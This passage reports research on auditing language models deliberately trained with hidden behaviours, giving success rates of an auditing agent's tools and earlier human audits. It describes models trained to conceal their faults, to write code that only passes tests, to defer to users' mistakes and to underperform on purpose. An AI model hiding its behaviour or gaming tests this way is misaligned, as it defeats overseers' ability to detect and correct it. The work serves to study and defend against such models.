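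The team trained each behaviour into some models using 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and into others using 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving this way. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. So the team collected the replies that disclosed it, had another model rewrite them without the disclosure, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. For half of the models, the team used a stricter method that also penalised the original replies.

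The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditing agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
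| Conversation and a tool that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The two best tools in the table used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall.

Petri's results seem to have distracted the agent. It questioned the model only about a third as often when it had them, and in half of the runs it used those questions to pursue Petri's own themes, such as self-preservation. The runs used the first version of Petri with its standard instructions, which were not written to cover all 14 behaviours. Petri did help with multi-turn behaviour. In 41 of 64 runs, the agent identified models that deferred to users' mistakes, compared with 17 without Petri.

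The agent sometimes failed to reach the right conclusion despite good evidence. For the models that wrote code only to satisfy the tests, one tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

The agent's success depended most on how the team had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours learned from documents when the training against confessions was milder. It found only 22.2% of those learned from conversations when that training was stricter, and no tool raised the rate for these models by more than about two points. AuditBench doesn't estimate how often the agent makes false accusations, because every model has something to find and the agent always gets ten guesses. Rosu and Wang's test includes innocent targets, so it can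 estimate false accusations for their own auditor.

Earlier tests used people as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams in a 2025 study found a model's hidden aim of exploiting its reward. In another 2025 study, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. These tests are hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot audit the same model again.

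A naturally misaligned model may be harder to catch than these test models. Training on one narrow behaviour leaves recognisable traces inside a model, while a fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be more diffuse and might have no one-sentence description to check an auditor's guess against. A more capable model could also hide its behaviour without being trained to deny it. But a model not trained to deny its fault might admit it, as many of the test models did at first. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which kind of training produces models most like future ones, so they recommend testing every auditing tool on models trained in many different ways.
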